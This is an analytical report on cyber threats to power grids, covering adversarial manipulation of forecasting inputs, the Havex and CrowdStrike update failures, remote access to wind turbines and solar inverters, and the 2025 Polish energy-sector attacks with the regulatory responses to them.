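Random errors do far less harm than errors chosen by an attacker. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) added random noise to the temperatures in a California load forecaster. With a typical error of 2°C, which the paper describes as normal for day-ahead weather forecasts, performance worsened by less than 10 per cent of its original value. The models and grids differ, so this is only loosely comparable with the sixfold increase in the Swiss experiment. But there is a good reason for the gap, because random errors push the forecast both up and down and partly cancel, while an attacker makes every change push it the same way. Testing a forecaster with random noise therefore doesn't show how it would perform under tampering.

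A large forecast error doesn't always cause a large loss. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. They trained a neural network to predict German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and from the previous day's prices. In one version of their attack, they altered the inputs to turn the predicted price curve upside down, so that a factory would buy electricity at the most expensive times.

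The attacker knew everything about the model. Even so, when the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90 per cent of their savings from shifting production. The direction of the changes mattered as well as their size, because an error costs money only if it leads to a different schedule.

Attackers could also tamper with weather data before it reaches the feed. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) showed that corrupted observations can change the extreme-weather forecasts of AI models such as GenCast, even when the overall statistics of the observations stay nearly normal. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) suggests that attackers could get in through less secure companies that supply data to the forecasters. Load records are another target. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates attackers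 who raise or lower part of a utility's historical demand data, so that a model fitted to the altered data makes poor forecasts from the start.

### Two utilities and one weather feed

Suppose two neighbouring utilities, A and B, buy temperatures from the same weather service. Their control networks have no connection to each other or to the internet. The temperatures go to the planning offices, and planners phone the power stations with the next day's schedule.

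The feed predicts 0°C for a winter evening, so each utility forecasts 5,000 MW of demand and schedules that much generation plus a 3 per cent reserve of 150 MW. The correct prediction was −3°C. If each degree colder adds 100 MW of demand, each utility will need 5,300 MW but have 5,150 MW, leaving it 150 MW short.

If B had used a separate, correct feed, it would have scheduled 5,300 MW plus a reserve of 159 MW. It could then have covered A's shortage if the power line between them had room. Because they share a feed, both utilities are short on the same evening, and neither can sell the other the power that neighbours normally provide. The air gaps around the two control networks do not prevent this.

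A planner using a printed table of temperatures and demand would also be wrong by 300 MW. A neural network can make the error larger, because it may react to a carefully chosen pattern of small temperature changes much more strongly than real customers would react to the weather. In the Swiss experiment, changes of about half a degree Celsius moved the forecast by more than 5 per cent of demand in some hours. In the example, it would take a change of 2.5 degrees to move the forecast that far.

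### Checks on incoming data

The simplest defence is a range check, which rejects values outside set limits. It would catch a missing temperature that the weather service had recorded as −999. It might not catch a mix-up of units, because a freezing temperature of 32°F misread as 32°C would still be plausible for July. Limits that vary with the season would catch that error, as would a rule against sudden jumps. A check on each file's date would catch yesterday's forecast arriving again.

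An attacker could get past such checks by removing impossible values, as Kortmann and Cramer did. Their algorithm sometimes produced solar power at night or negative wind power, which would have given the attack away. The remaining changes still affected the price forecast. In the two-utility example, 0°C on a winter evening would pass any sensible range check.

A second weather service is a better check, but the planners must choose how much disagreement to tolerate. Suppose each service typically errs by 2°C, independently of the other. Their forecasts then typically differ by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8°C. An alarm set at 3°C would go off in nearly 30 per cent of comparisons when nothing was wrong, and planners would soon ignore it. An alarm set at 6°C would give a false alarm only about 3 per cent of the time, but would miss a false shift of 3°C in roughly six cases out of seven. Comparing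 averages over many places or days works much better for detecting an error that always has the same sign.

Real services are not fully independent either, since they may use data from the same satellites and weather stations. If somebody corrupts a shared observation, both forecasts can be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error. A thermometer on the utility's own roof avoids that problem, but it can confirm a forecast only after the weather arrives.

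Operator review works best on the forecast itself, rather than on the data that goes into it. Few people would notice that some of a hundred temperatures had changed by two degrees, but an experienced planner might well question a forecast 10 per cent below that of a similar day last week. Unusual days are harder to judge, because the first hard frost of the year or a public holiday can change demand a lot. A wrong forecast also does the most harm on those days.

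Automatic detectors have the same difficulty. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, built one for altered readings from electricity meters, another input to load forecasts. Six small models each examine one kind of evidence, and a seventh decides whether to accept the data. To produce part of that evidence, the system hides the latest stretch of readings, has the forecasting model predict it from the earlier ones, and compares the prediction with the hidden readings. When the detector rejects data, a repair step looks for a similar stretch of clean readings from the same customer and uses it to smooth out the suspicious changes.

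The best version had an F1 score above 0.91 on every combination of data and attack that the researchers tried. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Repair reduced the error in the altered readings by up to 83 per cent. Detection and repair together took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within the 16-millisecond limit that the researchers based on an industry standard. They also had a language model search equipment logs for attacks and prepare its findings for a human to confirm. It found about 78 per cent of the attacks.

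These results are good, but they concern meter readings, not weather data. A heatwave can shift demand as sharply as an attack, so Shi and colleagues trained the detector on varied patterns to help it tell the two apart. The hardest case would probably be a heatwave worse than any in the records, because the repair step would have no similar period to work from and might smooth away a real rise in demand.

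Some plausible errors will get past all of this, and whether they do damage depends on the grid's spare capacity. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates a local grid recovering from a blackout in four separate sections. In the simulation, planners used load forecasts to decide which customers to reconnect at each stage, and an attacker altered a few of the weather values used to make the forecasts.

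In the worst section, four altered values were enough to make the plan fail at the second stage, when 81 per cent of demand was still without power. Another section recovered completely despite the attack, probably because its generators had enough room to adjust.

In the section that failed, with eight altered values, the plan allowed for 2,822 kilowatts when the real demand was 2,844, an error of less than 1 per cent. The Swiss forecasters made larger errors on correct data, so a plan this tight could fail without an attack. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more generation in reserve. They also suggest running the less flexible generators harder in the early stages, so that the flexible ones still have room to respond when a forecast is wrong.

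## Vendor updates: the Havex installers and the CrowdStrike file

An update replaces part of a plant's software, whereas a wrong temperature reading gives that software bad data. In 2013 and 2014, intruders hid the Havex malware in installers on the websites of three industrial suppliers. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that crashed millions of Windows computers. The infected installers worked normally, so customers had no reason to suspect them. CrowdStrike's file was genuine but caused crashes almost at once, so a check that would have caught it would probably have missed the Havex installers, and vice versa.

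### Three suppliers' websites

Security companies call the intruders Dragonfly or Energetic Bear. Symantec's *Dragonfly* blog post describes the attack on suppliers as the group's most ambitious method. The group also sent malicious email attachments and planted malware on websites that people in the energy industry visit. Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* later named the suppliers and products.

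| Supplier | Infected software | Time on the website |
|---|---|---|
| MESA Imaging, Switzerland | Driver for industrial cameras | About six weeks in June and July 2013 |
| eWON, Belgium | Program for remote access to controllers | Ten days in January 2014 |
| MB Connect Line, Germany | Remote-maintenance tools | 16 to 23 April 2014 |

The camera driver contained a program called Sysmain, and the other installers contained Havex. Both let the attackers control a computer remotely.

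The intruders apparently got in through flaws in the software that ran the websites, according to *Havex Hunts For ICS/SCADA Systems*, written for the Finnish security company F-Secure (Daavid, 2014). At eWON, they uploaded a corrupted installer and redirected the download links to it. One installer that F-Secure examined contained an extra file, mbcheck.dll, which was the Havex malware. The installer set up the supplier's program as usual and ran the malware alongside it, so the customer still ended up with a working system.

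*Defending Against the Dragonfly Cyber Security Attacks* (Langill, 2014) is the fullest account of the campaign. Langill, a control-system security consultant, estimates that each supplier had fewer than 50 employees. Anyone could download the software without logging in.

Customers downloaded 250 copies of eWON's infected program. The other suppliers gave no figures, but Langill estimated that about 350 victims were infected through MB Connect Line. He based this on the version of Havex in its installers, which analysts had found on 388 victims' computers. Together, the two suppliers would account for roughly a quarter of the 2,470 known Havex victims. The victims that F-Secure traced included German and French machine makers, two French educational institutions and a Russian construction company.

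The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* gives a much larger figure of 17,000 devices, but it covers every method the group used. The indictment accuses three officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, and no court has tested its allegations.

Langill argues that the target was drug manufacturing, because the three suppliers' products suit packaging machines and automated carts better than power stations. The indictment makes this less likely, because it describes a campaign against the energy sector, as Symantec had. The infected files were available to every customer, and Symantec judged in its white paper *Dragonfly* (2014) that most of the infected computers in the United States were of no interest to the attackers.

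### What Havex collected

Havex contacted a server controlled by the attackers over the web and downloaded further modules. One module listed the computer's files and running programs and copied its Outlook address book. The module also copied the settings for VPNs, the encrypted links technicians use to reach equipment remotely. eWON acknowledged that the malware could, in some circumstances, expose a customer's login for eWON's remote-maintenance service.

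Another module searched the local network for servers using OPC, a standard that lets Windows programs exchange data with industrial equipment. According to ICS-CERT's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), the module recorded each server's name, supplier and status. It could also list tags, which are the names of individual data points, such as the depth of water in a tower.

ICS-CERT found nothing in Havex that could change the equipment's settings, but in its tests the module occasionally crashed several common OPC programs. Langill ran the infected installers on a test network with real controllers. On some computers where the user had administrator rights, the module restarted several times a minute until parts of Windows crashed. Restarting the computer didn't help, because Havex started again too.

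Langill concludes that the campaign did not directly affect the performance of control systems. Symantec warned that the attackers could have disrupted energy supplies, and Langill thinks they could easily have added a module that wrote false values to OPC servers. The programming does seem easy, but an attacker with a list of tags still has to work out which values would cause damage. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of one plant to do that.

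### How an isolated plant could install it

A plant with no internet connection still needs drivers and configuration tools. Havex could have come in with them on a memory stick or laptop, much as Stuxnet came in with Step 7 projects, but the Havex attackers did not need to know that the plant existed.

Many victims installed the infected software to keep their control systems up to date. The usual defences would not have helped much. Langill notes that many plants switch off the software that blocks unknown programs when they install something new, and that many antivirus products could not recognise Havex until mid-2014.

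An air gap would still have made Havex almost useless on a computer that stayed in the isolated plant, because Havex needed its control server to send it modules and receive the stolen data. A laptop that went back to the office was a bigger risk. Langill found that the OPC module also read Windows's lists of recently used network locations, so it reported computers that were no longer connected. An engineer's laptop could therefore have revealed the names of machines on an isolated network after leaving it.

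Langill recommends that plants with an internet connection watch for unauthorised web traffic leaving the control network. The malware's command-and-control servers were mostly hacked blogs, which a control system has no reason to contact.

### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer.

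CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update. A sensor release is a new version of the program, including its AI models. CrowdStrike tries each release on its own computers, then makes it available to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. A content file contains settings that describe suspicious behaviour for the existing program to look for. CrowdStrike sent these files out quickly, without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike stresses that the files are not code, but their settings still determine what the program does.

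CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a sensor release added a feature to detect attacks that abuse the messages Windows programs send each other. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

For five months this did no harm. The feature's content files had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific pattern in that field. The sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

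Several checks had missed the mismatch. The tool that built the sensor did not compare the two numbers. The automated tests consisted of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that validated content files relied on the definition and expected 21 values. The sensor lacked a bounds check, which compares the position a program is about to read with the length of the list. Cloudflare's software did enforce its limit of 200 features, but it crashed when a file exceeded the limit.

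CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. At first staff had to fix them by hand, and Microsoft released a tool that started them from a USB drive. Someone would have had to drive out with the USB drive to fix a crashed computer at an unattended pumping station. About 99 per cent of sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

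### What stopped and what kept running

Delta, American and United grounded their flights for several hours, and airlines worldwide cancelled more than 3,300 flights that Friday, according to IBM's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*. The update did not affect the aircraft, but airlines also need computers to assign crews and check in passengers, so a failure in those office systems can stop flights.

Emergency dispatch systems in Phoenix and Portland also went offline, and operators wrote down callers' details by hand, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*. Some emergency call systems in Alaska and Ohio failed completely. The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident* lists hospitals, public transport and broadcasters among those affected. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho and Humphreys,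 2024) adds banks and retailers, and notes that such disruptions may spread more widely when a few companies supply many others.

The CrowdStrike outage seems to have done little harm to the US electricity grid. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, told Public Power Current that the outage had not affected grid operations. New York's grid operator said its power system and wholesale markets were running normally.

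A commentary on the utility-industry site Energy Central credits US reliability rules, under which utilities had to test the update before installing it. That may be right, but the operators' statements give no reason, and some control rooms may not have run Falcon. The commentary adds that control centres have full backups, but these would not have helped if the main and backup centres had both run Falcon and received the same file. Another Energy Central commentary is less confident about OT in general. It argues that engineers' workstations are still vulnerable to automatic updates, and that OT operators should wait at least several days before installing one.

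### What a digital signature proves

To sign a file, a supplier calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anybody alters the file. The supplier then uses a secret key to make a signature from the hash. The customer's computer calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature with the supplier's public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. As long as only the supplier has that key, the file came from the supplier and nobody has altered it since.

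The Havex installers had no supplier's signature, which Langill says made it difficult for customers to verify them. ICS-CERT recommended that suppliers sign their software. Signing would probably have exposed the infected installers if customers had checked, because the intruders seem to have controlled the websites but not the signing keys. It would not have stopped an attacker who could sign files in another company's name, as Stuxnet's developers did. ICS-CERT also suggested giving customers the hashes of genuine files. Suppliers need to send these through a channel other than the download website, since an intruder who can replace an installer there can also replace the hash posted beside it.

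The CrowdStrike file would have passed either check, because it came from CrowdStrike and nobody had altered it. Microsoft had also certified Falcon, a process that requires extensive tests of each sensor release. Those tests used the newest content files available at the time, so they could not cover a file CrowdStrike wrote later.

A signature does not show that software or a file of model weights will behave correctly. Similarly, a genuine command from a supplier's remote platform may still be wrong.

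### A staged release to 1,000 sites

After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release content files in stages and gave customers more control over when they install them. If a supplier sent a faulty update to 1,000 sites, with 1 per cent installing it a day before the rest, a fault like CrowdStrike's would crash machines at ten sites, and the supplier could withdraw the update before the other 990 installed it. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of machines first and then withdrawn it, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

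Other faults take longer to appear. If a fault appears within a day at a fraction q of updated sites, the chance that it appears at at least one of the first ten is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. If it appears at none of them, the other 990 sites install the update too.

| Share of sites where the fault appears within a day | Chance that the first ten reveal it | Average number of sites exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 |
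| 10% | 65% | 355 |
| 1% | 10% | 905 |

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching the last row's fault within a day, the supplier would need about 300 sites in the first group. Ten sites running the update for a month would give about the same chance, if the fault had a fresh chance of appearing each day. Both calculations assume that the first sites resemble the others. A first group of Macs, for example, would never have revealed CrowdStrike's fault, which affected only Windows.

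Releasing updates in stages would have done little against Havex, because the first customers to install them would have had nothing to report. Waiting two weeks between downloading an installer and using it might have worked better. eWON and MB Connect Line both removed the infected files within two weeks, so a customer could have learned of the problem before installing if the supplier announced it promptly. The infected camera driver stayed online for six weeks, so a two-week wait could have been too short in that case.

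### Testing new model weights

CrowdStrike treated its AI models more cautiously than its content files, shipping the models to customers only in staged sensor releases. The outage came from a content file, so it is not evidence that AI models make dangerous updates. But it does show how tests can miss a fault, and new model weights are harder to test than most small code changes.

CrowdStrike now tests every field with something other than a wildcard. This is practical because an engineer can go through the fields one by one. After a small code fix, a programmer can often work out which inputs reach the changed lines and test those. Retraining a neural network usually changes most of its weights, and each output can depend on a large share of them, so there is no short list of inputs to test. A model that reads 21 sensors, with only ten possible values for each, has 10²¹ possible inputs.

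Engineers therefore have to test a sample. If they try the new weights on 3,000 recorded cases and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (3/n, where n is the number of error-free tests). A model that makes one decision a minute at each of 1,000 sites makes 1.44 million decisions a day, so an error rate just below that limit would mean about 1,400 wrong decisions daily. The limit also applies only if future conditions resemble the recorded ones, which may not be true during the first hard frost of a winter.

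An update can also improve a detector's average accuracy while introducing new errors. Suppose an old fault detector caught 950 of 1,000 recorded faults, and its replacement catches 970. The new version might catch 45 of the 50 faults the old one missed, but miss 25 that the old one caught. If those 25 all involved one type of bearing, a plant that uses that bearing would be worse off after the update. The plant's operators would probably not notice until a bearing failed. A supplier that released the new detector in stages would therefore need to wait much longer than a day between stages.

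This difference between models and code is a matter of degree. A one-line change to a unit conversion can affect every output of a program, and engineers can test a small model with two inputs across its whole range. For larger models, they can run the new version alongside the old one for some weeks, without letting the new one control anything, and investigate each disagreement. The trial would have a good chance of exposing the bearing problem if such a fault occurred while it was running. It would not show how the plant responds once the new model's decisions change the readings.

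A separate limit on what the model can do is easier to test. If the water tower's controller always stops the pump at 7 metres, engineers can check that rule without knowing anything about the model's weights.

### The cost of waiting

A site that delays an update keeps the flaw the update would fix, and attackers can study the published fix to find that flaw. CrowdStrike justifies its rapid content files by saying that attacks now develop very quickly. A sensor with old content may not recognise a new method of attack.

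A rough calculation shows when delaying an update is worthwhile. Let f be the chance that an update has a fault that the first group would reveal, and h the daily chance that somebody exploits the unfixed flaw at a waiting site. If a faulty update and an intrusion do equal damage, waiting d days is worthwhile when f is greater than h × d. With h at 1 in 10,000, a one-day wait is worthwhile if more than one update in 10,000 is faulty, and a 30-day wait if more than 30 in 10,000 are.

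The right delay therefore depends on how easily attackers can reach the system. An air-gapped plant has a low h and can usually wait weeks, but a remote-access server on the internet may need a security fix the same day.

Testing can also become so expensive that operators stop updating. More than half of Dragonfly's victims were using Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported by the time Langill wrote. Langill says drug manufacturers in particular put off replacing it because regulators require them to revalidate a system after changing it, at considerable cost. An operator who had to do something similar for every new set of model weights might keep using an outdated fault detector for years after its supplier had corrected a known blind spot.

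## Vendor clouds: wind turbines and solar inverters managed from afar

Makers of wind turbines and solar equipment often keep a connection to their machines open all the time. Staff in one office can use it to read a turbine's faults, restart the turbine or change its settings. Thousands of sites with different owners then depend on one supplier's servers and on the company that carries its signals.

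### A satellite attack and 5,800 wind turbines

Enercon, a German manufacturer, monitored many of its turbines through KA-SAT, a satellite that also provides home broadband in Europe. Early on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems on the satellite's network went offline and did not reconnect.

In *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the network's owner, Viasat, traces the attack to a misconfigured VPN device. The attackers used it to reach the part of the network used to manage customers' modems, then sent genuine management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to join the network. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the modems' software or used the normal update process, so checking signatures on updates would not have stopped the attack.

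Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts (GW), according to Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). The turbines kept generating because each, like the water tower's controller, could regulate itself without outside instructions. Grid operators had their own access and could still reduce the turbines' output. But Enercon could no longer restart a turbine remotely after a fault and had to send a team, according to a company statement reprinted by Evwind.

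SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a later study by the consultancy DNV, claims that many wind plants without a backup link shut down. That conflicts with Enercon's account, which is first-hand and more specific. Some turbines may have stopped because of ordinary faults and then waited for a technician, which would explain part of the difference.

Repairs took about two months. Viasat said a factory reset would fully restore a modem, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was often quicker. By 22 March, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms and was still cut off from 618, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, it had reconnected more than 95 per cent of the turbines, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Many of the farms had never had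 a second link. Enercon replaced modems at some sites and switched others to the mobile phone network.

Two other companies in the German wind industry, the turbine maker Nordex and the maintenance company Deutsche Windtechnik, later chose to disconnect from the wind farms they served as soon as intruders got into their office systems. SolarPower Europe notes that the farms kept operating.

### How a supplier reaches a rooftop

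Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it into the alternating current that the grid uses. A home inverter usually also sends readings through the household router to the maker's cloud servers, and the owner can see them in an app. Installers and other service companies get access through the same servers, so the maker decides what each of them can do. The maker can usually change settings and install new software on every connected inverter of its brand.

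The router's firewall does little to prevent this, because the inverter opens the connection itself and receives commands as replies. *SUN:DOWN*, slides from a research project by the security company Forescout, notes that inverters are not supposed to be directly reachable from the internet. Some owners and installers expose their equipment anyway. Just Security cites a count of nearly 35,000 exposed solar devices from 42 suppliers.

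Operators of large solar farms normally remove the inverter maker's direct access once the plant is running, and pass on updates themselves. But about 65 per cent of Europe's solar capacity in 2024 was on roofs, according to SolarPower Europe.

Sites that buy different brands of inverter can still be linked through a shared management service. One such service, Solarman, is independent of the inverter makers and has access to roughly 200 GW of solar capacity. The security company Bitdefender found flaws that would have let an attacker take over any Solarman account.

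### Why a sudden loss matters

Alternating current in Europe completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz), and the heavy rotors of conventional generators turn in step with it. When a large power source goes offline, the rotors supply the missing energy by slowing down, so the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. Power stations held in reserve then raise their output. If the frequency still falls to 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers to prevent a wider collapse.

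At first, the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

50 × P / (2 × E) hertz per second,

where P is the lost power and E is the energy stored in all the rotors. Suppose E is 1,500 gigawatt-seconds, a plausible figure for a very large grid. Losing 3 GW makes the frequency fall by 0.05 Hz a second, so it would take 20 seconds to reach 49 Hz if nothing responded. Losing 10 GW leaves only 6 seconds. If the same 10 GW faded over an hour, as it does on many evenings when the sun goes down, operators would have time to start other power stations.

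Ordinary solar inverters have no rotor. On a bright day with low demand, solar power pushes conventional generators off the grid, which reduces E just when an attacker would have the most solar output to switch off.

### How many inverters an attacker would need

The Forescout and DNV studies give different thresholds. The table converts them into household inverters of 10 kilowatts (kW), all running at full output.

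| Sudden loss | Inverters | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 300,000 | The reserve that the European grid must hold, according to DNV |
| 4.5 GW | 450,000 | Enough to bring the frequency down to 49 Hz, according to earlier research cited by Forescout |
| 10 GW | 1,000,000 | DNV's estimate of what would probably start a chain of outages |

At half output the attacker would need twice as many inverters, and at night the attack would not work. Breaking into 300,000 inverters separately, at one a minute, would take about seven months. An attacker who controlled a maker's servers might need only one set of commands.

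Forescout's researchers looked for flaws in products from six of the world's ten largest solar suppliers. They found 46 new ones, all in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, and the three companies have since fixed them. The researchers also catalogued 93 older flaws, of which 38 per cent were in monitoring devices, 25 per cent were in cloud systems and only 15 per cent affected inverters directly. Forescout claims in its summary that the new flaws could have given attackers control of a whole fleet, but it is more tentative in its slides, where it puts a question mark after "potential control of a fleet".

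The summary also says an attacker would need less than 2 per cent of Europe's inverters, a figure that comes from dividing 4.5 GW by the roughly 270 GW of installed solar capacity. This assumes the inverters are running at full output. The researchers took the 4.5 GW from earlier work and did not test it themselves.

DNV carried out its study for SolarPower Europe, the industry's trade association. DNV scored ways of misusing remote access from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood, then multiplied the three scores. An intruder taking over a manufacturer's access scored 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, and a manufacturer misusing its own access scored 5 × 5 × 1 = 25. DNV rated both as high risks. The scores are rough, and DNV accepts that nobody can accurately predict the likelihood of an attack.

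DNV then used shipment records to estimate how much capacity each maker could reach. Huawei shipped 114 GW of inverters to Europe between 2015 and 2023. DNV assumed that 70 per cent of them were online and estimated that Huawei could reach about 80 GW. The 3 GW is less than 4 per cent of that. DNV counts seven makers that could each reach more than 10 GW, but its published shipment figures support only six.

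Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. DNV treated any remote access as full control, including the power to install software, though it acknowledged that many brands restrict it. Its guess about how many inverters are online is optimistic, because it thinks the true share is higher, at above 90 per cent.

The 3 GW threshold is the weakest part of the argument, because the grid keeps a 3 GW reserve to survive a loss of that size. In 2023 two French nuclear plants tripped together, removing 2.66 GW, and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz. SolarPower Europe is more worried that an attacker could switch many inverters between two modes of operation, causing rapid voltage changes that might make protective equipment disconnect other generators. DNV simulated such attacks on models from Europe's association of grid operators, but the detailed results are confidential. DNV calls the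 10 GW figure an estimate that needs more research.

DNV reported in April 2025 that real attacks on solar equipment had so far been minor. In one, intruders took over about 800 monitoring devices and used them to hide thefts from bank accounts. In another, a pro-Russian group published passwords for 22 customers' sites in Lithuania but did nothing more with them.

### Undocumented radios

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries, including cellular radios in some of the batteries. The information came from two unnamed people who did not identify the makers, so no maker had a specific finding to answer. China's embassy in Washington objected that critics were stretching the idea of national security to smear the country's achievements.

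DNV looked for hidden access in its own tests of solar inverters and found no direct evidence of an intentional backdoor. SolarPower Europe adds that makers of industrial devices often include a second communication link, such as a cellular one, to improve reliability and support, and often document it poorly. An undocumented radio is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, though an attacker could still use the radio.

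For most rooftop inverters, the radio would change little, because the maker already has an open, documented connection through the cloud. It would matter much more to an owner who had disconnected the inverter from the internet and believed it was isolated.

### Thirty Polish sites with the same weaknesses

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. They did not need a supplier's cloud to do it, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team.

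Every farm used a FortiGate device as its firewall and remote-access gateway. Each device was reachable from the internet and required only a password to log in. The attackers wiped the devices afterwards, so investigators could not establish exactly how they got in. But companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given access to several farms, just as one software flaw shared by their devices could have.

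Behind the firewall, much of the equipment still had its default passwords. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers, which the attackers loaded with corrupted software that made the controllers restart endlessly. They deleted the files on controllers made by Mikronika. At every farm, they also reset the converters that link older equipment to the network, then gave them new passwords and unreachable addresses to slow repairs.

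Newer versions of the Hitachi software could check an update's signature, but nobody had switched the check on at these sites. The check might not have stopped the attackers anyway, because the versions in use had a flaw that let an attacker bypass it. Where an operator's computer no longer had the default password, the attackers failed to log in and the computer survived.

The companies that run the local grids lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable, according to analyses cited in the report.

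CERT Polska linked the attackers' servers to Dragonfly, the group behind the Havex installers. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

### From a wind farm into a heating plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described another attack from the same day, on a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people, and traced it to one of the wind farms.

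The wind farm and the heating plant both communicated with the local grid company over a private APN, a part of a mobile phone network reserved for one organisation's devices. The grid company required its systems to exchange data with the farm's controller over a serial protocol, which made it harder for an intruder to reach the company's network. But it had set no rules for the settings page of the farm's mobile router, and the attackers reached that page through the farm's firewall.

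The attackers scanned the private network from the router and found a heating plant controller that still had its default password. The controller was not on the internet, but they could reach it because the private network allowed any device to connect to any other. They used it to enter the plant's control network, which they explored for about a week.

On the morning of 29 December they switched several Siemens controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which kept the outage short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

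Contractors were working at the plant that day, so staff first assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. They reported the shutdown only for information, and CERT Polska looked further because it knew about the other attacks. Without those attacks, the records might have shown a maintenance error. This supports the warning by Thapa and colleagues, in their survey, that failures spreading between systems are hard to observe.

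CERT Polska found that the same network setting was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It advises operators to stop devices on a private APN from connecting to one another, and to trust the network no more than the internet if they cannot verify how someone else has configured it.

### Lithuania's law and European rules

Lithuania's parliament voted 79 to 1 in November 2024, with six abstentions, to restrict remote access to solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kW. LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024) reported that the country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above that size. Under the law, companies from countries that Lithuania's security strategy lists as threats, including China, may not remotely adjust the equipment's power settings or turn it on or off (pv magazine, 2024). New plants had to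 comply from May 2025 and existing ones by May 2026.

Owners can still buy Chinese inverters, but someone other than the maker must handle remote maintenance and updates. This removes the maker's direct control, but a maintenance company that takes over hundreds of plants becomes a shared point of failure. The company also has no easy way to spot malicious code in the maker's updates. Household systems fall below the law's size threshold, so the law would not cover any of the equipment in an attack on 300,000 inverters of 10 kW each.

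The European Union has no equivalent law. Its Cyber Resilience Act will require digital products, including inverters, to meet basic security standards from December 2027. When DNV reviewed the act in 2025, makers could certify their own inverters. Another EU law, NIS2, places duties mainly on operators of critical infrastructure, which leaves out most homeowners. DNV concluded that the risk of a maker misusing its own access would still be high under the existing rules. It recommended that the EU restrict remote control from outside trusted countries once a company has access to enough capacity to threaten the grid.

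The European Commission is also working on a ban on EU funding that would affect Chinese-made inverters. A spokesperson called the work "ongoing" in August 2026, according to S&P Global. A funding ban could influence new projects but would not change who has access to the inverters already on people's roofs.

The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with the Chinese companies they want to restrict, supports the Lithuanian law. It wants the EU to copy the law and keep high-risk suppliers from having any online connection to European electricity systems. Its secretary general said in PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China* that over 200 GW of European solar capacity uses Chinese inverters, equivalent to more than 200 nuclear plants. DNV's shipment figures support the capacity figure, but the comparison with nuclear plants is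 misleading because solar panels produce nothing at night and rarely reach full output.

### What remote maintenance is worth

A complete ban on remote access would create its own security problems. The makers fixed the flaws Forescout found, but the fixes still have to reach every inverter. A technician who visited ten homes a day would need 30,000 working days to update 300,000 inverters by hand. Many owners would probably never arrange a visit. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) points out that household energy devices have long working lives and that their owners tend to know little about security.

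Grids also need some remote control. On a sunny day with low demand, operators may have to reduce solar output to keep voltages within limits. A German law passed in 2025 requires solar systems above 100 kW to allow this. Local control has its own risks. In 2023, solar owners in Romania who wanted to sell more electricity used installers' passwords to disable a setting that let utilities reduce their output.

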